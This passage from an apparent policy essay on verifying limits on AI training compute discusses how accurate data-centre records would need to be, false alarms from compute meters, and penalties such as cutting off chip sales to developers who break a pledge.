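The records would have to be very accurate. By the same rough figure for an H100, a site with 100,000 chips could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 3% of that. In Iraq, UN inspectors never accounted for at least 5% of the imported growth medium. A 5% error in the site's records would be enough to hide a forbidden run, so inspectors could not rely on the totals alone.

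False alarms would be manageable if inspectors could follow them up. Kimpson and colleagues set their meter to raise a false alarm at 0.1% of honest sites per day of monitoring. Across 1,000 data centres, that would be about one false alarm a day. An inspector could then ask for the site's records and repeat a sample of its work.

The pledge would need a penalty that made a developer lose something it valued if it broke the pledge. The evaluators could publicize the breach, but publicity alone might not outweigh the gain from a better model. Chip makers and firms that rent out computing power could refuse to keep selling to the developer, as DNA suppliers can with their customers. But these firms are unlikely to turn away their largest customers voluntarily, so a government would probably have to require it. The same requirement could cover developers that never signed the pledge, at least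 in countries that depend on the same chip makers.
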